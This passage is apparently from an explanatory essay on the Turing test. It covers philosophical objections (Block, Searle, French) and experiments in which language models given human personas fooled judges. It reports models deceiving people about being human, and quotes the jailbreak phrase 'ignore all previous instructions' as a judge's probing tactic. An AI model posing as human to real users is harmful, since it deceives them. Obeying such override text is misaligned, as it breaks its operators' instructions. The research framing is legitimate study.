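Block imagines a large team of programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which at least one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing what an imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It can reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since one of the programmers thought of any clever pun it makes.

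Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the same idea in 1956, according to Shieber. Block added a careful account of what it proves. He claims only that some ways of producing replies rule out intelligence, however good the replies are. He doesn't claim that an intelligent machine has to work as people do, and says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they turned out to think by quite different methods. He compares the machine in his argument to a man named Jones, whose brilliant chess against two grandmasters is no evidence that he is clever, because he plays them at the same time and copies each one's moves against the other.

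The obvious difficulty is the table's size, which Block estimated himself. He took a figure of about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words and supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred sentences, so the number of conversations is:

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

Block also described a smaller machine that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. The number of possibilities then depends only on the judge's fifty sentences and falls to about 10⁷⁵⁰. That is still far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, so the reduction makes no practical difference.

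Block replied that the machine doesn't have to be buildable. The claim that intelligence simply is the ability to converse sensibly is about what the word means, so one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute it. He added, half-jokingly, that if matter were infinitely divisible, creatures the size of electrons could keep the records.

### Shieber's reply from the size of the table

Shieber grants Block's point that passing the test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But he thinks the test still works if the standard is weakened very slightly, from logical proof to statistical proof.

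He takes the idea from computer science, where an interactive proof lets someone check a claim that is too hard to verify directly. The checker asks random questions that a bluffer could answer correctly only by luck. If the bluffer has an even chance each time, the chance of twenty correct answers in a row is less than one in a million.

A conversation can show a general ability in the same way. Suppose that a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible questions, and a judge picks k of them at random. The probability that it handles more than three-quarters of those is less than:

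e^(−k/16)

For 100 questions, this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷. But the calculation assumes that the questions are random, and a judge who sticks to small talk samples only a small part of what people can discuss.

This would show that the machine can converse in general, but Block's table can do that too. Shieber therefore also has to rule out the table, and he does so by calculating how long a conversation any physical memory could cover. Spoken English carries roughly 5 bits of information per word, and people speak at about 200 words a minute, which makes 16.7 bits a second. Each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. The longest conversation that a table of N bits can cover is therefore:

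t = log₂(N) / 16.7 seconds

Most of the estimates in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) assume one bit stored in every Planck volume, a cube about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres across, which is far denser than any real memory.

| Memory | Longest conversation it can cover |
|---|---|
| One-mile radius, a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |
| One-mile radius, one bit per Planck volume | 23.1 seconds |
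| Roughly the size of the Earth, one bit per Planck volume | 25.2 seconds |
| Best possible size, allowing for signals to cross it and return | 26.9 seconds |
| The whole universe, ignoring travel time | 36.6 seconds |

Making the universe ten times wider would add only 0.6 seconds to the longest test a memorising machine could pass. A larger memory also takes longer to search, because no signal can travel faster than light. Beyond a certain size, a reply from the far edge would arrive after the test was over. Shieber concludes that the limit is too short for a memorising machine to pass anything worth calling a Turing test.

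The same formula applies to language models. A model with a trillion adjustable settings, each stored in 16 bits, holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A table of conversations that size could cover only about 2.6 seconds of talk. A model that talks sensibly for an hour must therefore work out most of its replies, even if it has memorised much of its training text. *Passed the Turing Test* uses Shieber's earlier estimate in the same way to argue against the common claim that these models can only remember.

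Block had anticipated part of this and suggested a hybrid, with a much smaller table and a set of conversational tricks for everything else. It wouldn't be perfect, but neither are people in long conversations, who get bored, misread things and change the subject. Shieber's calculation doesn't exclude such a machine. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) rejects the hybrid, insisting that the table must be exhaustive and can't rely on "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". That requirement seems right for the philosophical argument. Nobody has shown that tricks could carry a program through a long interrogation, and a program with enough of them might deserve some credit for intelligence.

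Another response, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the table is unintelligent but argues that the fault is in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If so, the example can't show that inner processes matter.

Block's principle still holds, but his example poses little practical threat. He also admitted that he couldn't say what kind of processing intelligence requires, beyond a certain "richness". Anyone who uses his argument against a real machine has to show that its processing lacks that richness, and the size of the table doesn't help to show this.

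### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, offered a more radical objection in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and sends back other characters, which are excellent answers. The people outside think that someone in the room understands Chinese, but the man understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position because it handles symbols by their form, and that no amount of this enables it to know what they mean.

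If Searle is right, better tests won't help, because every program that passes will have the same defect. Block's much weaker conclusion allows that a computer with the right processing could be intelligent.

The usual answer is the systems reply, which holds that any understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and notes. The man is only one component, like a part of a brain, and nobody expects one component to understand Chinese. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rulebook and work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders answer that the man would then be running a second mind that does understand Chinese, and that he could lack access to it, just as he lacks access to the workings of his own visual system.

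Searle's story is persuasive partly because it makes the work look simple. A language model with a trillion settings, all of them in use, performs about two trillion arithmetic steps for each word or part of a word. At one step a second, the man would need roughly 63,000 years to produce one. Searle's argument depends heavily on the intuition that nothing in the room understands, and people's intuitions about a man with a manual are a poor guide to a process of that size. This doesn't refute the argument, which is supposed to hold at any scale.

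Neither side has an experiment that would settle the matter. The dispute has limited practical consequences, however, because Searle accepts that the room's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's. A machine without understanding in his sense could still do a lawyer's or an engineer's work, and Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI is mainly about what machines will be able to do. Searle's objection is a bigger problem for Kurzweil's hope that people will one day merge with machines and live on in them, because a person would presumably want to go on understanding things.

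### French and the need for a human life

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French argued that the test is too hard because it would fail intelligence that isn't humanlike. He compared it to a test of flight devised by people on an island where the only flying creatures are seagulls. They decide that something can fly if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar. Anything that passes their test can fly, but aeroplanes, helicopters and bats all fail it.

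French thought that a judge could always expose a machine by asking what he called subcognitive questions, which draw on associations people have without deliberately learning them. For example, a judge might ask whether "Flugblogs" is a plausible name for a breakfast cereal, or how good a pile of dry leaves would be as a hiding place. People who grew up in the same culture tend to give similar ratings, and French believed that a machine could match them only if it had lived as they had. *Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) quotes his description of the test as one of "culturally-oriented human intelligence".

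He was right that an intelligent being from elsewhere could fail the test. A Martian would fail, and so might an intelligent person from a distant country who had never eaten breakfast cereal.

French's claim that only a human life could supply the answers looks wrong. In 2001 the computer scientist Peter Turney had a program answer a sample of French's questions based on how often words occurred together on some 350 million web pages. Its answers were reasonable, even though it had no sensory experience of the world. People record their associations in what they write, usually without meaning to, so a program can learn them from text. Language models do this on a far larger scale than Turney's program did.

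French expected that anything able to answer his questions would have had a life like a person's. If a machine can get the same answers from text, the test is easier for machines to pass, and passing it is no sign that the machine has had such a life.

### Average minds and exceptional machines

Kabbach thinks most people misunderstand what kind of intelligence Turing was after. At Bell Laboratories in 1943, Turing told colleagues that he wasn't interested in a powerful brain, only "a *mediocre* brain", something like that of the president of the telephone company. The machine has to pass for an ordinary person, who would make mistakes.

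Exceptional ability can therefore count against a player. At a public contest in 1991, judges repeatedly mistook a woman for a computer because she knew so much about Shakespeare. In contests in 2008 and 2012, judges often identified programs by their perfect spelling. Kabbach also cites a 2025 study by Restrepo Echavarría, who found that GPT-4 failed because it was too smart to be human. He proposes the term "artificial smartness" for systems built for correct and outstanding performance, and argues that ChatGPT is one of them. He thinks such systems are unlikely to pass because companies have little reason to sell a product that spells badly.

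That is an argument about what companies choose to build, and Kabbach acknowledges that developers could train the same models to err. They may not even need to, because they can give a model a persona prompt, a set of written instructions to play a particular human character, who could be casual, hesitant and ignorant of most subjects. Kabbach replies that the mistakes have to be the ones normal people make, and that identifying those is a serious scientific problem. But models learn from text that ordinary people wrote, which contains plenty of their mistakes to imitate.

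The point about ability still holds. To pass, a machine that knows more than any person has to conceal most of what it can do, and a judge who is fooled learns only that it can perform at the level it pretended to have. The test therefore can't show whether a machine has just reached human level or surpassed it long ago.

Kabbach raises a further problem with the word "average". No single judge is the average judge, so Turing's standard requires combining the verdicts of many. The judges will get their idea of normal behaviour from their own community. The human foils also know that they have to seem normal, so the machine may be competing with people who are acting out what they think a normal person would say.

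### Whether imitation is a bad goal

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, a 1995 conference talk, the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that computers are often valuable because they aren't like people, and that a truly human-like program "would be nearly useless". They thought the test had become a burden that damaged the field's reputation. They also found it circular. If the test measures human skill at conversation, and that skill is defined only as passing the test, then the test has no independent standard.

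Gonçalves replies that Turing chose conversation to argue on his critics' terms, not out of fondness for human beings. Turing was content with chess until 1949, when Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed it as too rule-bound and held up language as the mark of real thought. The man-and-woman game may also have been an answer to Jefferson, who had suggested that a real tortoise would expose a mechanical one because sexual behaviour depends on hormones.

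Hayes and Ford were partly right about usefulness. Hundreds of millions of people now use programs that converse almost as people do, and they plainly find them useful. But users also value these programs for being faster and better informed than any person, and most don't want to be deceived about what they are talking to.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made a related complaint in 2022, warning of a "Turing trap" in which machines that imitate workers replace them, and workers lose their bargaining power to whoever owns the machines. He would prefer machines that extend what people can do. Gonçalves doubts that the distinction between the two kinds of machine is clear enough to guide anyone. A nineteenth-century knitting frame extended what its operator could do, but it also put several other people out of work. Gonçalves would rather blame the way societies distribute the gains from automation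 than Turing's 1950 paper.

Both complaints are about what researchers should try to build. Passing the test could be an unwise goal and still be hard to achieve, so neither complaint is a reason to doubt that a machine that passed would be intelligent.

### Gullible judges

Weizenbaum's ELIZA is the standard evidence that people are too easily fooled. The program imitated a psychotherapist with a few simple rules. It looked for key words in what the user typed, chose the highest-ranked one and filled in a stock reply. If the user wrote that their father was afraid of everybody, the reply would be a question about what else came to mind about the father. The program also changed "you" to "I" and "me" to "you" so that it could turn the user's statement into a question. If it found no key word, it returned to something the user had said earlier or gave an all-purpose remark. According to Block,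 one version is about 200 lines of code.

Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to his program ELIZA in private. People now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to see intelligence or feeling in a program that produces human-like words. Block concluded that it would be silly to define intelligence by the verdict of judges whose suspicion and technical knowledge vary so much. He also noted that ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they were trying to find its limits.

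Turing already knew about the effect. Gonçalves quotes a 1948 report in which Turing said that playing chess against a machine felt like a contest with "something alive". Turing added that whether people see intelligence in a thing depends partly on their own state of mind and training, and that someone who has worked out its rules no longer sees any. Gonçalves thinks this is why Turing wanted ordinary judges. Experts tend to make the opposite mistake, often called the AI effect, of deciding that a task never needed intelligence once a machine can do it.

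The three-party test provides some protection against judges who see a mind in everything. Such a judge will see one in both players but still has to choose between them, so the tendency doesn't favour the machine as it does in a two-party test. But a forced choice can't correct a judge who has the wrong idea of how people talk, like those who mistook a woman for a machine because she knew so much about Shakespeare.

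Contests didn't always encourage better judging or better programs. The entrepreneur Hugh Loebner set up an annual prize in the early 1990s, and PC Therapist, a program very much in ELIZA's style, won the first three contests. In 1995, Minsky urged Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize". This history is a reason to distrust short contests with casual judges, but a much weaker reason to distrust the long, searching interrogation that Dennett had in mind.

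### The Royal Society's anniversary meeting

In October 2025 the Royal Society in London held a one-day meeting for the Turing test's 75th anniversary. According to *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* in Communications of the ACM, the speakers agreed that the test was outdated, mainly because people are easy to fool.

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, said Turing had "overestimated the intelligence of human beings". Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing who had known Weizenbaum, recalled Weizenbaum's shock that brief exposure to a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Kay suggested that papers should have a half-life, and that Turing's needed a fairly short one. The Oxford philosopher Peter Millican thought ELIZA had somewhat undermined the test by showing how easy it was to deceive people.

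The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that language models "pretty arguably" pass, but saw this as a reason to distrust the test. He argued that the models are flawed imitators that exploit the ELIZA effect, and that society is betting huge sums on AGI being near partly because these models can pass for people. Sarah Dillon, a professor at Cambridge, called language models "just sequence prediction machines". She counted seven different imitation games in Turing's paper and said that a pass proves only that a machine can imitate some of a person's intellectual operations. She also cited Turing's student Robin Gandy, who recalled that Turing wrote the paper quickly and with relish, as propaganda for the new field of computing.

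Several of the speakers' examples were about harm, such as lawyers who filed briefs containing things a chatbot had made up and teenagers who received dangerous advice. These are good reasons to warn people not to trust a machine just because it talks well. They don't show that the machine is unintelligent, since intelligent people also make things up and give terrible advice.

Dillon's remark about sequence prediction is closer to the philosophical question. Developers train a model to predict, but the training doesn't determine how the model does it. Being able to follow a proof, for example, helps a model predict the next line well. Like Block, Dillon would still have to show that the model's internal process is too poor to count as thinking. The mathematical results of 2026 make that claim harder to maintain than it was at the meeting.

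Her narrower claim about what passing the test proves is sound, and it also weakens the case for retiring the test. A measure of how well machines imitate people in conversation is still useful when many people may not know whether they are talking to a machine.

### Sufficient, necessary or useful

A machine could be intelligent without passing the test, as Turing himself accepted. For example, companies commonly train current systems to say that they are AI, and a model that answers honestly when a judge asks will fail at once, whatever else it can do. Human-level AI could therefore arrive before any machine passes, and a failed test in 2029 wouldn't show that Kurzweil was wrong about machine intelligence.

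Whether passing the test is sufficient depends on what passing is supposed to guarantee. It doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, because Block's table is conceivable. But because physical memory is limited, passing a long test by a determined judge comes close to guaranteeing that a machine can work out sensible replies. It doesn't guarantee understanding in Searle's sense, if that is separate from this ability. It also doesn't guarantee human-level AI, which includes abilities that a judge can't check through conversation.

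Moor thought the useful question was whether passing the test is good evidence of intelligence. In an exchange Shieber describes, the philosopher Douglas Stalker objected that a pass can always be explained instead by the machine following a computational procedure. Moor answered that intelligence explains the behaviour at least as well. The two explanations may be compatible, since following a very complicated procedure could be what makes a machine intelligent.

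The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely an intelligent machine is to pass than an unintelligent one. If, to use invented figures, an intelligent machine would pass a short, casual test 90% of the time and an unintelligent program that relies on tricks would pass 45% of the time, a pass only doubles the odds that the machine is intelligent. If long questioning by experts cut the unintelligent program's chance to 1% and left the intelligent machine's unchanged, a pass would multiply the odds by 90. Two reports that a machine "passed the Turing test" can therefore be very different in strength as evidence, depending on how the test was run.

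A program built to win the game is more likely to win by tricks than one built for other work, so its success is weaker evidence of intelligence. Language models fall somewhere between the two, because developers train them on human writing and then train them to be useful assistants, but testers add a persona prompt to make them seem human.

For the most capable systems of 2026, much better evidence about intelligence is available than the Turing test. Anyone can check whether a model can reason by giving it an unsolved problem and verifying the answer, and a judge's opinion of its casual conversation adds little to that. The test still measures how well a machine can pass for a person, though the result depends heavily on who is judging and for how long.

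## What experiments have found when machines take the test

Language models now pass short three-party tests if their instructions give them a suitable human character to play. In five-minute games, judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human, over a real person, 73% of the time. Results in other experiments have ranged from a draw to almost total failure for the machine. Its instructions seem to explain more of that difference than the length of the conversation does.

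### Eugene Goostman and the two-party tests

In June 2014, the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It had fooled 33% of the judges in five-minute conversations, and the organisers took Turing's 30% figure as the pass mark. Its developers had given it the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) repeats Copeland's suggestion that this character made the judges more tolerant of the chatbot's limited conversation.

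People congratulated Kurzweil on winning his bet, but he did not accept that he had won. He argued that presenting the chatbot as a child who speaks English as a second language in effect restricts the conversation, and that naive judges are easy to fool in five minutes. He had also asked the chatbot how many marbles a bowl would hold if he added two to the two already in it, and it replied that it had forgotten the number. It gave almost the same answer to a later question about marbles in boxes, and it kept asking where he lived after he had told it.

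Language models did better. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes the online game Human or Not?, in which more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats with either a person or a bot. They guessed correctly which it was 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when the partner was a bot.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran a public two-party test of GPT-4 with many different prompts. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports that judges took GPT-4 with the best prompt for a human in 49.7% of games. The figure was 22% for ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, and 20% for the older GPT-3.5. Judges took real people for human in only 66% of games.

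In a follow-up, Jones and Bergen told the models to play a terse young person who used slang, made spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously. GPT-4's score rose to 54% and GPT-3.5's to 50%, while real people scored 67%. Jones and Bergen reported that GPT-4 had passed, but 50% has no special meaning in a two-party test, since a judge who calls everyone human gives every machine 100%. The judges called real people human more often than they did GPT-4, so on average they could still tell some difference.

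### The three-party study

A three-party test removes this ambiguity because exactly one of the two players is human. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported two such experiments with five-minute chats. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, included both and added a third with fifteen-minute chats.

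The five-minute experiments involved 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Another 205 Prolific workers took part in the fifteen-minute experiment, for a total of 489 participants. Jones and Bergen preregistered each experiment, meaning they publicly recorded their hypotheses beforehand, so they couldn't choose a convenient pass mark after seeing the results.

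The judge saw two chat windows side by side, one with a person and one with a machine. At the end, the judge said which one they thought was the person, gave a confidence rating and explained the choice. In the five-minute experiments, each participant played four rounds as the judge and four as the human being judged, and got no feedback between rounds. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that instant answers wouldn't give it away. A typical conversation had eight messages, about four of them from the judge.

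Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. In the basic prompt, they told a language model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. They also gave it recent news and facts that the participants would know, such as the current psychology courses. In the persona prompt, they added a character, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

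The table shows how often judges picked each machine as the human.

| System | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
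| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |

If judges couldn't tell a machine from a person, they would pick the machine as the human about 50% of the time. They picked GPT-4.5 with the persona well over 50% of the time among both Prolific workers and students, more often than chance could plausibly explain. They picked LLaMa with the persona more often than the real people among Prolific workers, and about as often among students.

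Judges guessing at random would also pick each machine as the human 50% of the time, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA as a check. The judges usually identified it as the machine, which shows they were paying at least some attention. Without a persona, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

Jones and Bergen had picked the persona prompt after trying five prompts on seven models. Choosing the best of many combinations tends to inflate the score, but the 73% comes from a later test with new participants, so it isn't inflated in this way.

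OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by the time of the fifteen-minute experiment, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 instead. It scored 59%, only just significantly above chance. Because the model had changed, we can't tell from the lower score what effect the extra time had. LLaMa is a better comparison because it kept the same prompt and its judges came from the same source. Its score among Prolific workers fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be due to chance, but together they suggest that the extra ten minutes helped the judges a little.

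### What judges asked

The judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games, for example about the other player's job or day, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They asked directly whether the player was human in 19% of games. They tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing's sample questions about chess and arithmetic did, in only 12%.

The judges were most accurate when they did something odd, such as typing nonsense, or tried a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to override a model's instructions. Few of them tried either, and Jones and Bergen couldn't tell whether these tricks work or whether the people who thought of them were better judges. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Models learn from a great deal of writing about things like falling in love, so they can easily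 produce more of it.

When judges explained their choices, they most often cited a player's writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). They were most often right when they cited how directly a player handled questions, or when they decided a player was human because it didn't know something. One judge correctly picked a human for not knowing something "that any AI should know". Similar reasoning sometimes led judges to take ELIZA for a human, because they thought no modern AI would be so rude.

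It isn't clear whether people can learn to tell machines from humans more accurately. In the 2024 two-party test, judges who knew more about language models and had played more games were more accurate. In the three-party experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made a consistent difference.

### Where to set the pass mark

Whether GPT-4.5 passed without a persona depends on the pass mark. Judges picked it as the human in 50 of 141 games and identified the real person in the other 91, or 64%. That is within Turing's forecast that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time, but it fails a 50% standard because the judges did clearly better than guessing.

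The verdict also depends on who the judges were.

| Judges | Correct identifications | Within Turing's 70%? | Clearly better than guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 47 of 65 (72%) | No | Yes |
| Prolific workers | 44 of 76 (58%) | Yes | No |
| Both | 91 of 141 (64%) | Yes | Yes |

The model fails on both counts when students are the judges but passes on both with Prolific workers, because 58% of 76 games is close enough to half that luck could explain the difference.

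Turing's 70% threshold is a very low bar for a machine. Prolific workers identified the human in 53 (73%) of their 73 five-minute games against ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. If ELIZA had fooled them in two more games, that rate would have fallen just below 70% and fulfilled Turing's forecast.

The 50% standard has a different weakness, which is that a small experiment can miss a real difference between machines and people. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if judges do not do significantly better than chance. The evidence for GPT-4.5 with the persona is much stronger, since judges in both groups picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person.

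### A test of humanlikeness

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now measures humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence. In 1950, a lack of intelligence may have seemed like the main thing that would give a machine away, but computers are now so good at arithmetic and chess that judges no longer treat these skills as signs of a human. Bergen said the models won by making humanlike mistakes, not by displaying knowledge, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

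The persona effect supports this interpretation. GPT-4.5 scored 73% with the character and 36% without it, although its underlying abilities were the same in both cases.

A machine can seem more human than a human because judges compare each player with their own idea of how people and machines behave. A person who is formal or unusually well informed may not fit that idea. Jones and Bergen considered the objection that a machine picked as the human 73% of the time has failed the test, because judges can distinguish it from people. They answered that people would also differ in how often judges believed them. They also suggested that the human participants might have matched GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Only the machine was coached in the experiment, and nobody has tried coaching the people this way.

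Another objection is that the persona is just a trick. Jones and Bergen replied that superficial mistakes can make a machine fail, but avoiding them isn't enough to win, because the machine must also seem more human than the real person it competes with. That is a good answer to the charge that judges will believe anything, but it doesn't show that the judges were looking for anything deeper than casual writing.

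Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tested whether judges fail because the machine's text contains no clues or because they miss the clues. More than 3,800 people read short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, each followed by one answer from a person and one from a GPT model. Some were asked to pick the human answer and others the machine's. On a scale where zero means guessing, people scored 1.10 at picking the human answer over GPT-4's but only 0.27 at picking it over GPT-5's. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typos and punctuation still separated human answers from GPT-5's with about 93% accuracy. GPT-5 scored 2.01 as a judge.

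The answers therefore still contained clues, but people were bad at using them. The figures come from single written answers rather than live conversations, so they don't carry over directly to the three-party test. They do suggest that a better judge could sometimes tell a machine from a person when other judges can't.

If the test measures humanlikeness, scores on it shouldn't closely follow general ability. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) compared 37 AI systems with 636 people in 72,191 tests across six tasks, including conversation, image captions and word association. An earlier version, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022), found little relation between how well a system imitated people and its scores on standard measures of AI performance.

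### Temtsin's test in New Zealand

Temtsin and colleagues thought earlier experiments had strayed too far from Turing's instructions, so they set no time limit. They also excluded computer science and philosophy students from the machine game, because Turing had said in 1952 that judges shouldn't be experts on machines. As a benchmark, they ran Turing's man-and-woman game. They analysed 37 games of each kind, with 185 participants across both.

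The judges identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine in 36 of 37 games, or 97%. In the man-and-woman game, they were right in 16 of 37, or 43%. By Turing's standard, the model failed. The number of games was small, but the difference between the two rates is far too large to be due to chance.

The man-and-woman result also helps in choosing a pass mark. With 37 games, 43% is not significantly different from 50%, so Temtsin and colleagues conclude that later experiments could skip this game and use 50%, which supports the standard Jones and Bergen chose. Taken literally, the New Zealand benchmark would require a machine to win at least 57% of its games. GPT-4.5 with the persona and GPT-5 would both pass, and LLaMa with the persona would narrowly fail.

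Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to play a student at the university and to answer "in formal language for up to two sentences", with frequent grammatical errors. Few students chat like that, so the instructions probably hurt the model's performance. The researchers also chose GPT-4-Turbo over GPT-4 because it cost less, and stronger models were available by the time they published.

Temtsin and colleagues object that the persona in Jones and Bergen's earlier two-party test resembled Goostman, a young character from whom judges expect little. The objection also applies to the later three-party experiments, which used a similar persona. But the students in those experiments were about 21 on average, so an introverted young person who used slang wouldn't have stood out among them, and GPT-4.5 still won 69% of its games. Goostman's character gave it a much bigger advantage, because it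 had an excuse for not understanding the questions.

### The Finnish test

Nearly all this evidence came from English speakers, and language models are trained on far more English than any other language. Segersven and Henttonen (2026, *Cultural Competence in Context*) therefore ran a three-party test in Finnish and predicted in their preregistration that the model would fail. They expected a model trained mainly on published text to sound wrong, because everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the written standard. In earlier games of this kind between people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

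The experiment tested GPT-5.2, and 36 people completed it in May 2026. Each person was a judge and, at the same time, the human contestant for another judge. Each judge typed a question and saw one answer from a person and one from the model. Judges had to do this at least three times before giving a final verdict. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

GPT-5.2 passed the test. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The judges also gave a verdict after each question. Of those 178 verdicts, 66 were right, 70 were wrong and 42 were undecided.

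Colloquial Finnish often misled the judges. In 23 verdicts, the judge explicitly took it as a sign of a human, but only 2 of those verdicts were right and 15 were wrong. In one game, the judge asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old selves. The human's advice was to take up exercise earlier and to buy Bitcoin on turning 18. The model's answer was vaguer, but the judge took it for the human's because it had a missing comma and a casual verb form.

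Judges did better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, or tested known weaknesses of language models. Those who looked for a personal life tended to be less confident in their verdicts, even though this approach was more reliable than judging by language.

Segersven and Henttonen also changed how the prompt was made, by describing the experiment to GPT-5.2 and asking it to suggest a prompt for an imitator. It came up with the persona of a casual Finnish adult aged 18 to 35 who forgets details, changes their mind and avoids lists. Bergen had suggested that models can appear human but may not be able to work out how on their own. Although the researchers had to ask it to, GPT-5.2 worked this out well enough to pass.

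Two features of the design make the result less impressive. The software told the model to write about as much as the human had, so judges couldn't identify it by length, though it isn't clear how much this helped. The experiment also had only 36 games, and the model would still have passed if judges had been right in 23 of them, or 64%. Judges identified the human at the same rate against GPT-4.5 without a persona, and in that larger sample the model failed a 50% standard.

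### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Model | Length of game | Character in the prompt | Judges who were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, first two | GPT-4.5 | up to 5 minutes | introverted young person, slang | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen, third | GPT-5 | 15 minutes | the same | 41% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | unlimited, average 14 minutes | student, formal language with errors | 97% |
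| Segersven and Henttonen | GPT-5.2 | unlimited, 30 to 100 minutes | casual Finnish adult | 47%, with 8% undecided |

Temtsin and colleagues attribute their different conclusion to the lack of a time limit. Their own data don't support this well, since judges who took longer were no more accurate. GPT-5 and LLaMa also passed in games about as long as the average one in New Zealand. The Finnish games were longer still, but they are weak evidence about long interrogations because the judges were also answering someone else's questions and typically asked only about five of their own.

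The evidence is strongest for the effect of the prompt, because Jones and Bergen assigned prompts at random within the same experiment and the persona doubled GPT-4.5's score. The character in New Zealand wrote formally, which is a poor choice when so many judges go by style. The model probably mattered too. GPT-4-Turbo was the oldest language model in the table, but nobody has run it in a three-party test with Jones and Bergen's persona, so the effects of its age and its prompt can't be separated.

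The choice of judges also made a large difference. Machines scored between 6 and 21 percentage points lower with students than with Prolific workers. The students asked more logic and maths questions, but they were more accurate with nearly every other kind of question too. Jones and Bergen think the students may have benefited from knowledge they shared with the human foils, such as where people eat lunch on campus. The New Zealand judges also came from the same university as their foils, and practised with a dummy chatbot before the game.

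Specialist knowledge may help in the same way. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or training.

Language mattered less than Segersven and Henttonen expected. Finnish gave the judges a cue that they trusted, and GPT-5.2 could imitate it.

### Newer models and other kinds of test

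GPT-5.2 appears to be the most recent model tested against people in an ordinary three-party test, although much stronger models came out during 2026. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) covers some 2026 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but they had to imitate one another instead of people. Their ranking broadly matched the usual rankings of ability. Zhang and colleagues found no such match when AI systems imitated people, which fits the view that passing for a person is a separate skill.

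Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) made the task harder in *Who are you?* by asking whether a machine could pass for one particular person. They built a system from ten years of one researcher's private messages and had 20 of the researcher's friends and colleagues act as judges. Judges chose the system over a friend imitating the researcher in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance. The rules also banned the obvious way to catch an impostor, which was to ask personal questions unrelated to the set topic, such as what the judge had given the researcher for a birthday.

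Di Maio and colleagues put 17 people and 19 language models into three-minute group chats of four, then asked everyone, including the models, who was human. People still sometimes took models for humans.

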